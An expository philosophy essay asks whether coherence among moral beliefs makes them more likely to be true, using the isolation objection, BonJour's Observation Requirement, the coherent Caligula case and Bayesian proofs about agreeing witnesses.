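# Whether coherence among moral beliefs makes them more likely to be true

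## What does it mean to say that coherent moral beliefs are more likely to be true?

Coherence, in the theory of knowledge, is the degree to which beliefs support, explain or agree with one another. Coherentists hold that this mutual fit is what justifies a belief, and that no beliefs form a privileged foundation for the rest. Coherentism has few defenders in the theory of knowledge at large. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, moral epistemology, the study of how people could know or justify moral claims, is probably the only field where it is widely accepted. Whether coherence also makes moral beliefs more accurate is a separate, harder question.

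Suppose a woman believes that breaking a promise is always wrong. She also believes that she did nothing wrong last week when she missed a lunch she had promised to attend so that she could drive an injured neighbour to hospital. These beliefs cannot both be true. She decides that an emergency can justify breaking a promise, and notices that the same idea explains why she approves of lying to protect someone from an attacker. Her moral beliefs are now more coherent. Are they also more likely to be true?

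Suppose someone makes her moral beliefs consistent without concluding that she wronged a friend. Most people would probably say that her beliefs are now more likely to be true, and they may be right, but this needs an argument. She has examined only her own opinions, and she could also have restored consistency by deciding that she did wrong her friend.

### Why the question presses on realists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. Some accounts add that true moral claims are true independently of what any person or group believes or would accept. If slavery was wrong even in societies that had a well-worked-out defence of it, then whether slavery is wrong is a separate question from whether people's opinions about it fit together. A realist who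 accepts this has to explain why the fit among those opinions should be any guide to whether slavery is wrong.

Constructivists can connect coherence to truth more directly. They hold that if there are moral truths, those truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions. Christine Korsgaard, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) discusses at length, contrasts her view with strong realism. Strong realists think that some procedures for answering moral questions are correct because they track moral facts that exist anyway, whereas Korsgaard thinks that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them. If the correct procedure is coherent reflection, then coherence bears on truth by definition, much as getting the most votes bears on winning an election. For realists,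 coherence and truth may well go together, but they have to show this, just as someone would have to show that the candidate with the most votes is the best one.

Constructivists disagree about how much coherent reflection settles. Sharon Street, who defends a version inspired by David Hume, holds that truth about what people have reason to do is always relative to a practical point of view. She accepts that one can conceive of an ideally coherent Caligula whose aim is to make people suffer, and that he would have reason to do so. Korsgaard denies that he could be fully coherent, since on her view anyone who values anything must value humanity to be coherent. A realist doesn't need to take a side, because she will say that Caligula is wrong about torture even if his outlook has no internal flaw. She therefore has to allow that coherent moral beliefs could be false, and any claim about what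 coherence makes *likely* has to be compatible with that.

Constructivists define moral truth in terms of the end point of reflection, so they can at least say how truth is related to coherence. But they still have to ask whether each gain in coherence brings a person closer to the truth. The woman with the broken promise is a long way from any such end point, and she may have removed her contradiction by dropping the very belief that full reflection would have kept. Expressivists, who think that moral claims express attitudes such as approval rather than beliefs about facts, would have to restate the question before they could answer it.

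Some realists could deny that coherence has anything to do with moral truth, but this would make it harder for them to explain what moral evidence is. They need an explanation because no observation of what people do or want establishes by itself what they ought to do. One of the standard explanations described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that ethics works like science. People tentatively accept specific judgments, look for general principles that explain them, and then treat the judgments and the principles as evidence for each other. Realists who give this explanation rely on coherence as evidence, so they need it to make moral beliefs more likely to be true.

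### A test of truth or truth itself

Philosophers have used "coherence theory" for two different doctrines. A coherence theory of truth defines a true proposition as one that coheres with some specified set of propositions, such as the largest consistent set that people actually believe. A coherence theory of justification concerns only what gives a person good grounds for a belief. Most modern coherentists accept the theory of justification but reject the theory of truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out.

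Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that anyone who accepts coherence as the test of truth must also deny that truth consists in correspondence to objective facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* reconstructs his argument, if truth did consist in correspondence, coherence could not be the test, because nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches the facts. Nicholas Rescher replied that this works only if "test" means *infallible* test. A smoke alarm is a good test for fire, even though a fire is not the same thing as a ringing alarm and burnt toast sometimes sets the alarm off.

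Rescher's reply lets the moral realist state the view that coherence is a good but fallible sign of moral truth, but it does not show that the view is correct. People trust smoke alarms because they know how smoke sets them off. The isolation objection, a long-standing criticism of coherentism, is that nothing comparable connects the internal fit of a belief system to the world outside it.

Someone who claims only that coherence justifies moral beliefs still seems to need a connection between coherence and truth. A justified belief, in the sense that concerns the theory of knowledge, is one that a person properly holds *for the sake of believing the truth*. If coherence had no bearing on truth, it would be hard to see why it should count as justification of that kind rather than as a kind of tidiness.

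### Four things that go by the name of consistency

Arguments about coherence and truth go wrong easily, because people use "consistent" and "coherent" for several different properties.

*Logical consistency* is the weakest of them. A set of beliefs is consistent if they can all be true together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2+2=4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs are consistent, but none of them gives any reason to accept the others.

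*Coherence* in the sense of mutual support requires more than consistency. The beliefs that Moe is wincing, that he is squealing, that he is yelling "that hurts" and that he is in pain cohere in this sense. No three of them logically imply the fourth, but Moe's pain would explain the other three. Among moral beliefs, someone might think that tax evasion is wrong, that grown children should visit their parents and that bullfighting is cruel. These beliefs are consistent but don't support one another. Someone else might think it wrong to read a friend's diary, to listen at a colleague's door or for an employer to open the staff's private letters, and also think that people have a right to decide who learns about their private lives. This principle explains the three judgments and is supported by them.

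The bullfighting list lacks coherence, but it isn't incoherent, because nothing in it conflicts with anything else. Removing a contradiction is therefore different from building up support, and evidence that one of them brings people closer to the truth doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

Degrees of belief have *probabilistic coherence* when they obey the laws of probability. If someone is 70% confident that the death penalty is wrong and 50% confident that it is not wrong, her degrees of belief are incoherent, because the two figures should add up to 100%. She could fix this by changing one number, but her moral beliefs would not support one another any better than before.

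Finally, people call someone consistent if they give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Someone whose opinions thoroughly contradict each other can still do this.

The sense at issue in most of the philosophical debate is mutual support, and the definitions of it vary a good deal. A. C. Ewing proposed in 1934 that every belief in a coherent set must follow logically from the others taken together, which would exclude Moe and nearly everything else that people believe. C. I. Lewis relaxed this in 1946: it is enough that the others, taken together, make each member more *probable*. The fullest of the traditional accounts comes from Laurence BonJour's 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, which has five criteria:

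1. A system of beliefs is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. Its coherence rises with its degree of probabilistic consistency. (Someone who believes a thing while also rating it as very improbable loses ground here.)
3. Its coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferential connections between its beliefs.
4. Its coherence falls to the extent that it breaks up into subsystems with few inferential connections between them.
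5. Its coherence falls with the presence of unexplained anomalies in what the person believes.

BonJour gives little guidance on how to combine the criteria, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and this matters a lot in ethics. A utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being, can connect almost every moral belief she has to a single principle, so she does very well on the third and fourth criteria. But she may have no good explanation of why nearly everyone, herself included, recoils from killing one patient to save five with his organs. A person who believes in a dozen separate duties has no such anomaly, but has far fewer connections among her beliefs. BonJour's list does not settle which of them has the more coherent outlook. Philosophers have since proposed numerical measures of coherence, partly to get definite answers in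 cases like this.

The first criterion is also harsh if the "system" is everything a person believes, since a single contradiction would then discredit all of those beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that reading because confusion about set theory should not affect whether someone has good grounds for believing that she is in pain. The criteria make more sense when applied to smaller groups of related beliefs.

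### Reflective equilibrium

When moral philosophers try to make their views more coherent, they mostly use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgments, which are the moral judgments she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would account for these judgments, and where the two clash she revises one or the other until they agree. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she fits principles to her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections to them. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and she may abandon any of her initial judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version, because it requires considering every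 plausible principle and every relevant argument. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* nonetheless describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and records a disagreement about what it achieves. Rawls described it as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose any objective moral truths, while David Brink, a realist, thinks that it can provide evidence of them.

### What "more likely" means

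To say that coherence makes beliefs more likely to be true is to make a claim about probability, and a few basic terms are enough to state it properly. The *prior probability* of a claim is its probability before some piece of evidence comes in, and the *posterior probability* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes's theorem connects the three. It is simplest in terms of odds, where *H* is the claim and *E* the evidence:

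$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore moves the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the test were positive for 30% of sick patients as well, the ratio would be 1 and the result would not change the odds.

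In the moral case, *reports* play the role of the test result. A report is anything that indicates that a proposition is true, such as a witness's statement, a memory or a moral intuition. The woman's sense that she did right by her neighbour is a report. Its likelihood ratio depends on how much more we should expect her to have that sense if she did right than if she did not. Unlike the test's ratio, it cannot be calculated from clinic records. The probabilities must also be degrees of confidence rather than frequencies, because basic moral truths, if there are any, do not vary from case to case as illness varies from patient to patient.

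Philosophers call coherence *truth-conducive* if, other things being equal, a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be jointly true, meaning that every belief in it is true. This probability is normally the posterior one, which takes into account that the person has these beliefs or has received these reports.

The phrase "other things being equal" matters because coherence is not the only thing that affects how confident one should be. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann list three things that determine how confident one should be in what a group of independent sources report: how surprising the information is, how reliable the sources are, and how coherent the information is. To isolate coherence, they imagine a scientist who runs two tests to locate a genetic disease on the human genome. In one version, the tests point to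 two narrow regions that nearly coincide. In the other, they point to two broad regions that barely overlap, and the overlap is in exactly the same place as in the first version. The tests are equally reliable in both versions, and the location is equally surprising. Yet it seems clear that the scientist should be more confident about the location when the two results agree closely. This strong intuition is behind the idea that coherence is truth-conducive.

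The same clause answers a weak objection. A fanatic with an elaborate ideology may have a more coherent moral outlook than his decent, muddled neighbour and be much further from the truth. This does not show that coherence fails to be truth-conducive, because the two people's moral judgments may have differed in reliability to begin with. It does show that the claim is little help in comparing actual people, since other things are seldom equal between them. The claim is also only comparative. Yudkowsky's patient is more likely to be sick after the positive test than before it, but is still probably healthy. Likewise, coherence could make a moral outlook more likely to be true and still leave it probably false.

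## Could a coherent moral outlook be wrong throughout?

Critics of coherentism suspect that a moral outlook could be coherent and still almost entirely false, as a detective novel can be. A good detective novel is more coherent than most people's memories of last week. The butler's limp explains the uneven footprints, the footprints explain why the gardener lied about the gate, and by the last chapter there are no loose ends. Someone who mistook the novel for a true account would gain several hundred beliefs that support one another very well but are nearly all false.

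### Isolated systems and rival systems

The novel illustrates the isolation objection, which runs roughly as follows:

1. How coherent a set of beliefs is depends only on how the beliefs relate to one another.
2. Whether the beliefs are true depends on facts that hold regardless of how the beliefs relate to one another.
3. A feature that depends only on relations among beliefs can indicate such facts only if something also connects the beliefs with the facts.
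4. Coherence neither includes nor guarantees a connection of this kind.
5. Therefore coherence by itself gives no reason to think that the beliefs are true.

Constructivists reject the second premise for moral beliefs, but realists are committed to it. The third premise is plausible for beliefs of any kind. Close agreement between two thermometers is evidence of a room's temperature if they respond to heat, but not if someone has glued both needles at 20. The words "by itself" in the conclusion leave open that coherence is a good reason once something connects the beliefs with the facts.

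The alternative systems objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a variation on the same theme, is about how many coherent systems there could be:

1. For any coherent system of beliefs there is, at least in principle, another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it.
2. Incompatible systems cannot both be wholly true.
3. If coherence were enough for justification, each of these systems would be justified for anyone who believed it.
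4. Therefore coherence alone cannot tell anyone which system is true, and a theory that makes it sufficient would justify all of them.

A coherent moral theory can easily have an equally coherent rival. In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) treats a moral theory as coherent if its principles are consistent, if a path of justification connects each principle to all the others, and if it has an answer to every moral question that is legitimate by its own standards. Utilitarianism does well on all three conditions. Its single instruction to maximise the good settles conflicts between lesser rules, justifies those rules and provides an answer to every question. But a theory with the single instruction to maximise suffering would do just as well, and would require roughly the opposite actions.

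This comparison covers only the structure of the two theories. Most people would expect moral intuitions to count against the second, but they need not do so for everyone. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, whom Street accepts as possible and Korsgaard does not. Gibbard and Street are interested in the coherence of Caligula's aims, so to test coherence among moral *beliefs*, we have to give him some. Suppose he believes that other people's suffering is good, that he ought to cause as much of it as he can, and that mercy is a vice. An execution he watches strikes him as obviously right, and he is appalled when he sees a nurse comfort a patient. His principle explains these reactions, which in turn support it. He makes no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, but a realist will say that nearly all his moral beliefs are false.

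The two objections are distinct. If Korsgaard is right that Caligula could not be fully coherent, perhaps only one moral outlook could be. It would then have no coherent rivals, but a realist would still have to explain why it should match facts that don't depend on anyone's outlook. Suppose instead that people's moral beliefs respond to moral facts as reliably as their eyes respond to colours. Someone could still write down an equally coherent rival system, but it would be no more of a threat to those beliefs than the novel is to a police report.

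The number of possible rivals is also weak evidence of how probable each one is. Street compares the realist's position to a lottery. If moral truth is independent of us, she argues, we are probably among the unlucky ones who are "hopeless at recognizing it", just as Caligula is. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) replies that we give every lottery ticket the same odds because we know how the draw works, and that nothing similar requires us to give every possible moral system the same odds. This reply is fair, and it also works against anyone who infers from the number of its competitors that a coherent outlook is probably false. But a realist who uses it relies on a view about which moral systems are plausible to begin with, and that view has to come from something other than coherence.

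### BonJour's attempt to let the world in

Coherentists face the same problem with beliefs about the physical world, and BonJour's 1985 book attempts a detailed solution. His central idea is the *cognitively spontaneous belief*, a belief that a person does not infer from anything else. For example, someone looks at a desk and simply finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. BonJour took from Wilfrid Sellars the idea that something outside a person's system of beliefs can cause such a belief, while other beliefs in the system justify it.

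Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, describes how someone looking at a red book on a desk could justify her belief that it is there. She believes that she has a spontaneous visual belief about the colour of a medium-sized object, that the conditions are suitable (including decent light and working eyes), and that spontaneous beliefs of this kind, in these conditions, are very likely to be true. She can conclude that there is probably a red book on the desk. A man who thinks he has recognised someone in the dark, or who sees a fat man in a hall of mirrors, cannot give the same argument, because he has no reason to think that beliefs formed in those conditions are reliable.

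BonJour then added the Observation Requirement, which says that a justified system of empirical beliefs must contain spontaneous beliefs that are likely to be true *according to the system itself*. He also required that someone actually hold the system and apply it. These requirements seem to rule out the novel. Anyone who tried to live by it would soon observe things that contradict it, such as a supermarket where it describes a manor house, and her beliefs would not stay coherent for long.

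In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) conceded that this requirement doesn't work. A novelist can write a narrator who has spontaneous beliefs and considers them reliable. If only fit among beliefs counts, the narrator's beliefs meet the requirement. To exclude them, BonJour had to appeal to the fact that the spontaneous beliefs really occur, not just to a belief that they do, and a pure coherentist isn't entitled to that fact. Susan Haack had posed the dilemma in *Coherentism Discomposed*. The requirement can be read as compatible with coherentism, but then it doesn't guarantee any input from experience. If it is read as guaranteeing that input, it is no longer coherentist.

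A moral realist could accept the reading that gives up pure coherentism, because she wants to know whether coherence is a guide to truth and doesn't particularly need it to be the only thing that justifies beliefs. But she then has to say what the input is in ethics.

### Could moral intuitions serve as observations?

Suppose a woman sees a man at a bus stop kick his dog and at once believes that he did wrong. She doesn't infer this belief from anything, so it is cognitively spontaneous in BonJour's sense. She can also specify good conditions for forming such beliefs, much like those Rawls set for considered judgments. But she still needs a reason to think that spontaneous moral beliefs formed in these conditions are very likely to be true.

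Optics and anatomy explain how the red book causes her to believe that it is red. She can also pick the book up or ask a colleague what colour it is. She knows of times when she has seen something wrongly, and how she found out. If she tries to compile a similar track record for her moral intuitions, she has to use other moral beliefs to decide which were correct.

Using moral intuitions to check moral intuitions is circular, but people also use their eyes to check their eyes, so the circularity can't be a decisive objection. A more important difference is that sight constantly surprises people, while moral intuitions do so only sometimes. Someone who expects a book to be blue can't help seeing that it is red. Similarly, a man who grew up hearing that public floggings were good for everyone may be horrified when he attends one. His horror didn't come from his principles, so intuitions can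 bring in something new from outside a person's system of beliefs.

It is harder to show that they bring in information about moral facts. Perhaps the man is responding to the cruelty of the flogging, or perhaps he just can't stand the sight of blood. Sayre-McCord, in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, points out that we seem able to explain all our moral views with physical, psychological and social facts, without assuming that any of the views are true.

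Caligula can use BonJour's argument too. He has spontaneous moral beliefs when he is calm and well informed, and he considers them reliable because they have agreed with his principle for years. His outlook therefore satisfies the Observation Requirement as well as anyone's. He is also less likely to encounter contrary evidence than the reader of the novel, who will soon see things that contradict it, whatever she expects to see. Caligula may never have a moral intuition that contradicts his principle, because both come from the same temperament.

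### Do moral facts cause moral beliefs?

How a realist can respond to the isolation objection depends on what kind of realist she is. Naturalists, including Brink, think that moral facts are natural facts, or are made up of them, and therefore have effects. Richard Boyd, for example, takes goodness to be a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to reinforce one another, such as friendship and cooperation. He thinks people learn about it from experience, partly by finding out which social arrangements work. Sayre-McCord similarly thinks that the injustice of an institution can help explain social unrest, and that the value of an activity can help explain why people regularly find it satisfying. If explanations like these are correct, they provide the connection between moral beliefs and moral facts needed to answer the objection.

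Sayre-McCord adds that the explanations work only if we may already assume that institutions of that kind are unjust, or that activities of that sort are good. Caligula agrees that people revolt when a ruler starves them, but he denies that injustice explains the revolt, because he thinks that starving them was right. Boyd can reply that "good" refers to whatever property has causally regulated people's use of the word. If Caligula learned the word from other people, he is talking about the same property as they are and is mistaken about it. This explains how he could be wrong, but he could not discover his mistake by examining how well his beliefs fit together.

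Many non-naturalists deny that moral facts cause anything. They think the wrongness of torture is more like a truth of mathematics than like the colour of a book. They therefore need another connection between moral facts and our moral beliefs, and a common proposal is that anyone who properly understands certain basic moral claims is thereby justified in believing them. The comparison with mathematics helps, since few people think numbers must cause our beliefs about them for us to know arithmetic. However, Caligula seems to understand the claim that suffering is bad but think it is false. The non-naturalist has to say that his understanding is defective in a way that leaves his logic and his knowledge of non-moral facts intact.

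The philosopher Scott Hill also uses the word "isolation", but he means the thesis that moral properties lack causal powers. He argues that this thesis leads to moral scepticism. If it is true, our moral beliefs would have been the same even if the moral facts had been different. Hill compares our moral beliefs to elaborate opinions about the inhabitants of a planet too distant to affect us. He does not defend the thesis itself, so a naturalist can accept his reasoning and reject the thesis.

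Hill's argument would threaten even a person who had a single moral belief and no system, so it is not about coherence. The isolation objection applies even to beliefs about things that certainly have causal powers, such as books and desks. The two arguments are connected only because someone who accepts Hill's thesis cannot answer the isolation objection by appealing to causal contact.

### What coherentists can say about Caligula

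Realists used to think that they had to be foundationalists. Samuel Clarke, Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore combined realism with the view that people know some moral truths without inferring them from anything. In his chapter *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology* (1989), Brink disputes that realists must be foundationalists. He holds that coherence with considered moral beliefs, *among other things*, is evidence of objective moral truth.

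Those other things make his position strong. If someone's moral beliefs fit well with her beliefs about how she acquired them, what distorts judgment, and how anyone could detect a moral fact, she can explain why her moral beliefs would tend to be true. A defender can add that scientists are in a similar position, because they judge their instruments by theories that they tested with instruments. Anyone who accepts this in physics but rejects it in ethics needs to explain why.

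But Caligula can have such beliefs too. He may think that pity is a reflex that helps weak people survive, and that only a few strong minds can see past it. This would explain why his own judgments are reliable and why everybody else disagrees with him. Brink can say that this explanation is false and ours is true. If so, the coherence of our beliefs may be evidence of moral truth while the coherence of Caligula's is not. But since the two sets of judgments are equally coherent by hypothesis, the difference lies in how well each responds to the facts.

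Norman Daniels, who did much to develop wide reflective equilibrium, looked for a constraint from outside the judgments that a moral theory is meant to fit. He thought that background theories, for example about the nature of persons or the role of morality in society, should help decide between rival sets of principles. He also required that these theories be supported at least partly by judgments other than the ones the principles already fit, because otherwise they would just repeat those judgments.

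A slaveholder might defend slavery by claiming that the people he enslaves are incapable of running their own lives. If his moral beliefs have to cohere with the historical and psychological evidence, he loses that defence. This is an advantage of wide reflective equilibrium over the narrow kind, because many of the worst moral outlooks have relied on false factual claims.

Caligula, however, has no false factual beliefs to correct. He knows from psychology exactly how much his victims suffer, and their suffering delights him. A background theory on which all persons are free and equal would count against his outlook, but he has no reason to accept it, because the separate moral judgments that might support it are as warped as his others. Psychologists might trace his tastes to a brutal childhood, and this could shake his confidence in those tastes. But people who argue that evolution undermines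 moral beliefs offer a similar explanation of sympathy, so Caligula would need some reason to trust one of these origins over the other.

Sayre-McCord says that a belief is justified to the extent that it coheres with the rest of what a person believes, but that the coherence of a set of beliefs is *no* reason to think them true. He uses an analogy to explain how both claims can be right. On one standard theory, a choice is rational if it maximises expected utility, meaning the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Someone who takes an umbrella does so because it might rain and she doesn't want to get wet. The fact that taking it maximises her expected utility reflects how these reasons add up, and isn't an extra reason to take it. He thinks coherence similarly measures how strongly a person's other beliefs support a given belief.

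He can therefore accept the conclusion of the isolation objection and remain a coherentist. He also accepts that people could be justified in holding abhorrent moral views. He suspects that in many actual cases they are not, because they ignore plenty of evidence against their views out of prejudice, fear or self-interest. But someone could grow up in an environment so distorted that the available evidence supported such views. The ideally coherent Caligula ignores nothing he has reason to accept, so on this theory his beliefs are justified, though terribly wrong, provided that he holds them because of his evidence.

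Sayre-McCord's theory may well be correct about what it is to believe responsibly. Michael DePaul defended a similar position in his dissertation, *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* (1983), arguing that reflective equilibrium cannot guarantee truth but is the only method that leads people to rational moral beliefs. Neither gives the realist the reason she wanted for thinking that coherent moral beliefs are more likely to be true. Sayre-McCord comes closest when he suggests that good canons of reasoning tend to move people towards the truth in the long run, *given accurate information*, but Caligula lacks accurate moral information.

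### Not sufficient, but possibly relevant

Caligula is a problem for coherentism because his beliefs can be as coherent as a decent person's, not simply because he could be justified and wrong. Justified beliefs can be false on almost any theory. But if coherence were all that either person had to go on, they would have equally good grounds for incompatible conclusions, and neither would have any reason to think that they were the one who was right. The objection therefore defeats the claim that coherence is sufficient for justification, if justification means having good reason to think that a belief is true. It does not affect Sayre-McCord's weaker kind of justification, because he does not claim that coherence provides such a reason.

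It doesn't follow that coherence is irrelevant. That would require coherence to make no difference even when a person's beliefs have some connection with the facts, which is very hard to believe. When two working thermometers agree, people are right to be more confident about the temperature. Independent witnesses who tell the same story, C. I. Lewis's favourite case, seem similar. Most influential coherence theorists give some beliefs a special status, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and many of their theories are versions of *weak foundationalism*, the view that coherence can increase the credibility that beliefs already have but cannot create it. Even when BonJour abandoned pure coherentism, he expected the correct theory to have a major coherentist component.

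A realist who accepts this should notice that becoming more coherent can also lead someone away from the truth. Suppose that Caligula, before he became ideally coherent, now and then felt sorry for a prisoner and spontaneously believed that it would be good to let her go. This belief conflicted with nearly everything else he thought about morality, so he dismissed it as a moment of weakness. That made his outlook more coherent, but he gave up one of his few true moral beliefs. A kind person who once thought that a rival deserved to suffer would drop that belief for the same reason, but hers would be false. Whether the procedure removes a true belief or a false one depends on the judgments a person starts with.

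## Can agreement among beliefs create credibility, or only increase it?

If coherence can lead people towards the truth or away from it, depending on the judgments they start with, a realist needs to know how good those judgments have to be. C. I. Lewis thought each judgment needs at least a little credibility of its own before coherence can help, while BonJour, in his 1985 book, thought it needs none. They argued about witnesses rather than moral judgments, and calculation can settle most of their disagreement.

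### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 Lewis imagined several "relatively unreliable witnesses" who independently tell the same detailed story, which may be improbable to begin with. If they are telling the truth, we should expect them to agree. But a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so several false witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one. Lewis concluded that agreement can make a story highly probable even if each report barely supports it.

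Lewis wanted to use this reasoning to explain why people can rely on their memories. He insisted that each memory must start with some credibility, however small. Without it, he thought, memories would be no more believable than daydreams we know we are making up, no matter how well the memories fit together.

BonJour thought Lewis had misunderstood his own example, and that it shows "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". If the witnesses are independent and enough of them agree, the only available explanation will be that they are telling the truth. He thought this would hold even if they were all known to be habitual liars, and that cognitively spontaneous beliefs work in the same way. This would greatly help a moral realist, who could admit that a single moral intuition is worth nothing as evidence and still claim that many intuitions that fit together are worth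 a lot.

### The proof

Suppose a crime has ten suspects, including Smith, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Let *A* be the claim that Smith did it, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two witnesses' reports that he did. The dispute concerns three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names and states as follows.

*Conditional Independence* requires that, once it is settled whether Smith did it, the first accusation makes the second neither more nor less probable:

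$$P(E_2 \mid A) = P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E_2 \mid \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)$$

*Nonfoundationalism* requires that neither report, taken alone, makes Smith's guilt any more or less probable:

$$P(A \mid E_1) = P(A \mid E_2) = P(A)$$

*Coherence Justification* requires that the two reports together make his guilt more probable:

$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) > P(A)$$

BonJour's view is that the third condition can hold along with the other two, and Lewis's is that it cannot.

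Reports that satisfy Conditional Independence can still be related. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, gives the example of a father whose son tells him that there is a leak in the bathroom. The father now has more reason to expect his daughter to report a leak too, because there probably is one. But once he knows whether there is a leak, his son's report gives him no further information about what his daughter will say, because each child's report depends on the leak and not on the other child.

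Michael Huemer first proved in 1997 that the three conditions are inconsistent. The proof needs only Bayes's theorem:

1. By Nonfoundationalism, *E*₁ does not change the probability of *A*. This is possible only if the first witness is just as likely to accuse Smith when he is innocent as when he is guilty, so that *P*(*E*₁ | *A*) = *P*(*E*₁ | ¬*A*). The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does the second witness's.
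2. By Conditional Independence, we can multiply the probabilities of the two reports. If Smith is guilty, the probability that both witnesses accuse him is *P*(*E*₁ | *A*) × *P*(*E*₂ | *A*). If he is innocent, it is *P*(*E*₁ | ¬*A*) × *P*(*E*₂ | ¬*A*).
3. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is the first of these products divided by the second, which is 1 × 1 = 1.
4. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by 1, so *P*(*A* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = *P*(*A*), and Coherence Justification is false.

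A third or a hundredth witness of the same kind would just multiply the odds by 1 again.

The proof covers only witnesses who make exactly the same claim, and coherence among beliefs is rarely like that. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* quotes the philosopher James Van Cleve on this point. Van Cleve gives the example of someone who seems to remember hearing a commotion in the night and smelling a skunk, and who now sees that the rubbish bin has been knocked over. These fit together without repeating one another.

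Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended the proof to reports with different contents. One witness claims that Robert has a gun, for instance, and another that he is a professional criminal. Each claim makes the other more probable. But if each report depends only on the fact it reports, and neither is any evidence by itself, then the two reports don't change the probability that both claims are true:

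$$P(A_1 \wedge A_2 \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A_1 \wedge A_2)$$

Robert may have a gun, be a criminal, both or neither. The two reports are equally probable in all four cases, so they don't favour any of them. The same would be true of two moral intuitions, one that it is wrong to read a friend's diary and one that it is wrong for an employer to open the staff's letters. However well they fit together, the intuitions would not be evidence that both acts are wrong unless at least one of them already had some value as evidence.

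### How much a little credibility can do

How much the accusations raise the probability of Smith's guilt depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose his prior probability of guilt is 0.1, or odds of 1:9, and each witness is twice as likely to accuse him if he is guilty as if he is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 2. After *n* independent accusations, the odds are 2ⁿ:9. The probability of guilt is 0.18 after one accusation, 0.31 after two and 0.99 after ten. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the probability stays at 0.1 however many witnesses accuse him.

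These numbers support most of what Lewis believed about his witnesses. Anyone who hears only one witness should still think Smith is probably innocent, but ten together are nearly conclusive.

If the second witness instead repeats whatever the first one says, then once the first has accused Smith, the second is certain to accuse him too, whether or not he is guilty. The second accusation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.18. Lewis made the same point by remarking that if copied testimony counted as evidence, unreliable reporters could serve the truth by getting together and fudging their stories into agreement.

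Olsson notes that partial copying weakens the effect of agreement without removing it. Suppose each witness, acting independently, would accuse Smith with probability 0.6 if he were guilty and 0.3 if he were innocent, but there is an even chance that the second witness will copy the first. The second accusation then raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.18 to about 0.21, instead of the 0.31 it would reach if there were no chance of copying.

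### Why BonJour's claim seems right

Many people find the proof hard to accept when they think about particular cases. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche considers twenty witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, who independently accuse Smith. It seems absurd that Smith's probability of guilt should still be 0.1.

It would be absurd, but these witnesses aren't worthless. Suppose that a truth-teller always names the culprit and a liar picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness who is equally likely to be either will accuse him with probability 1/2. If he is innocent, the witness will accuse him only if the witness is a liar and happens to pick him, which has probability 1/18. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a single accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9.

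Olsson and the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji both pointed out that an accusation is worthless only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. It would still be a surprising coincidence if three such witnesses all lied and all picked Smith. But Shogenji observed that the three are 729 times as likely to all be lying as to all be truthful, which exactly cancels the effect of the coincidence.

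Roche thinks BonJour did not mean to disagree with this. On his reading, a report has no credibility for BonJour if, given the report, its content is as likely to be false as true (*P*(*A* | *E*₁) = 0.5). The witnesses who are equally likely to be liars or truth-tellers fit this description, and their agreement is excellent evidence.

BonJour's remark about habitual liars also makes sense on this reading. If each witness lies 80% of the time, a single accusation makes it only 20% likely that Smith is guilty, but five independent accusations raise the probability to about 87%. This doesn't work if the witnesses lie too often. If they lie 95% of the time, each accusation makes Smith less likely to be guilty, and agreement among them lowers the probability further.

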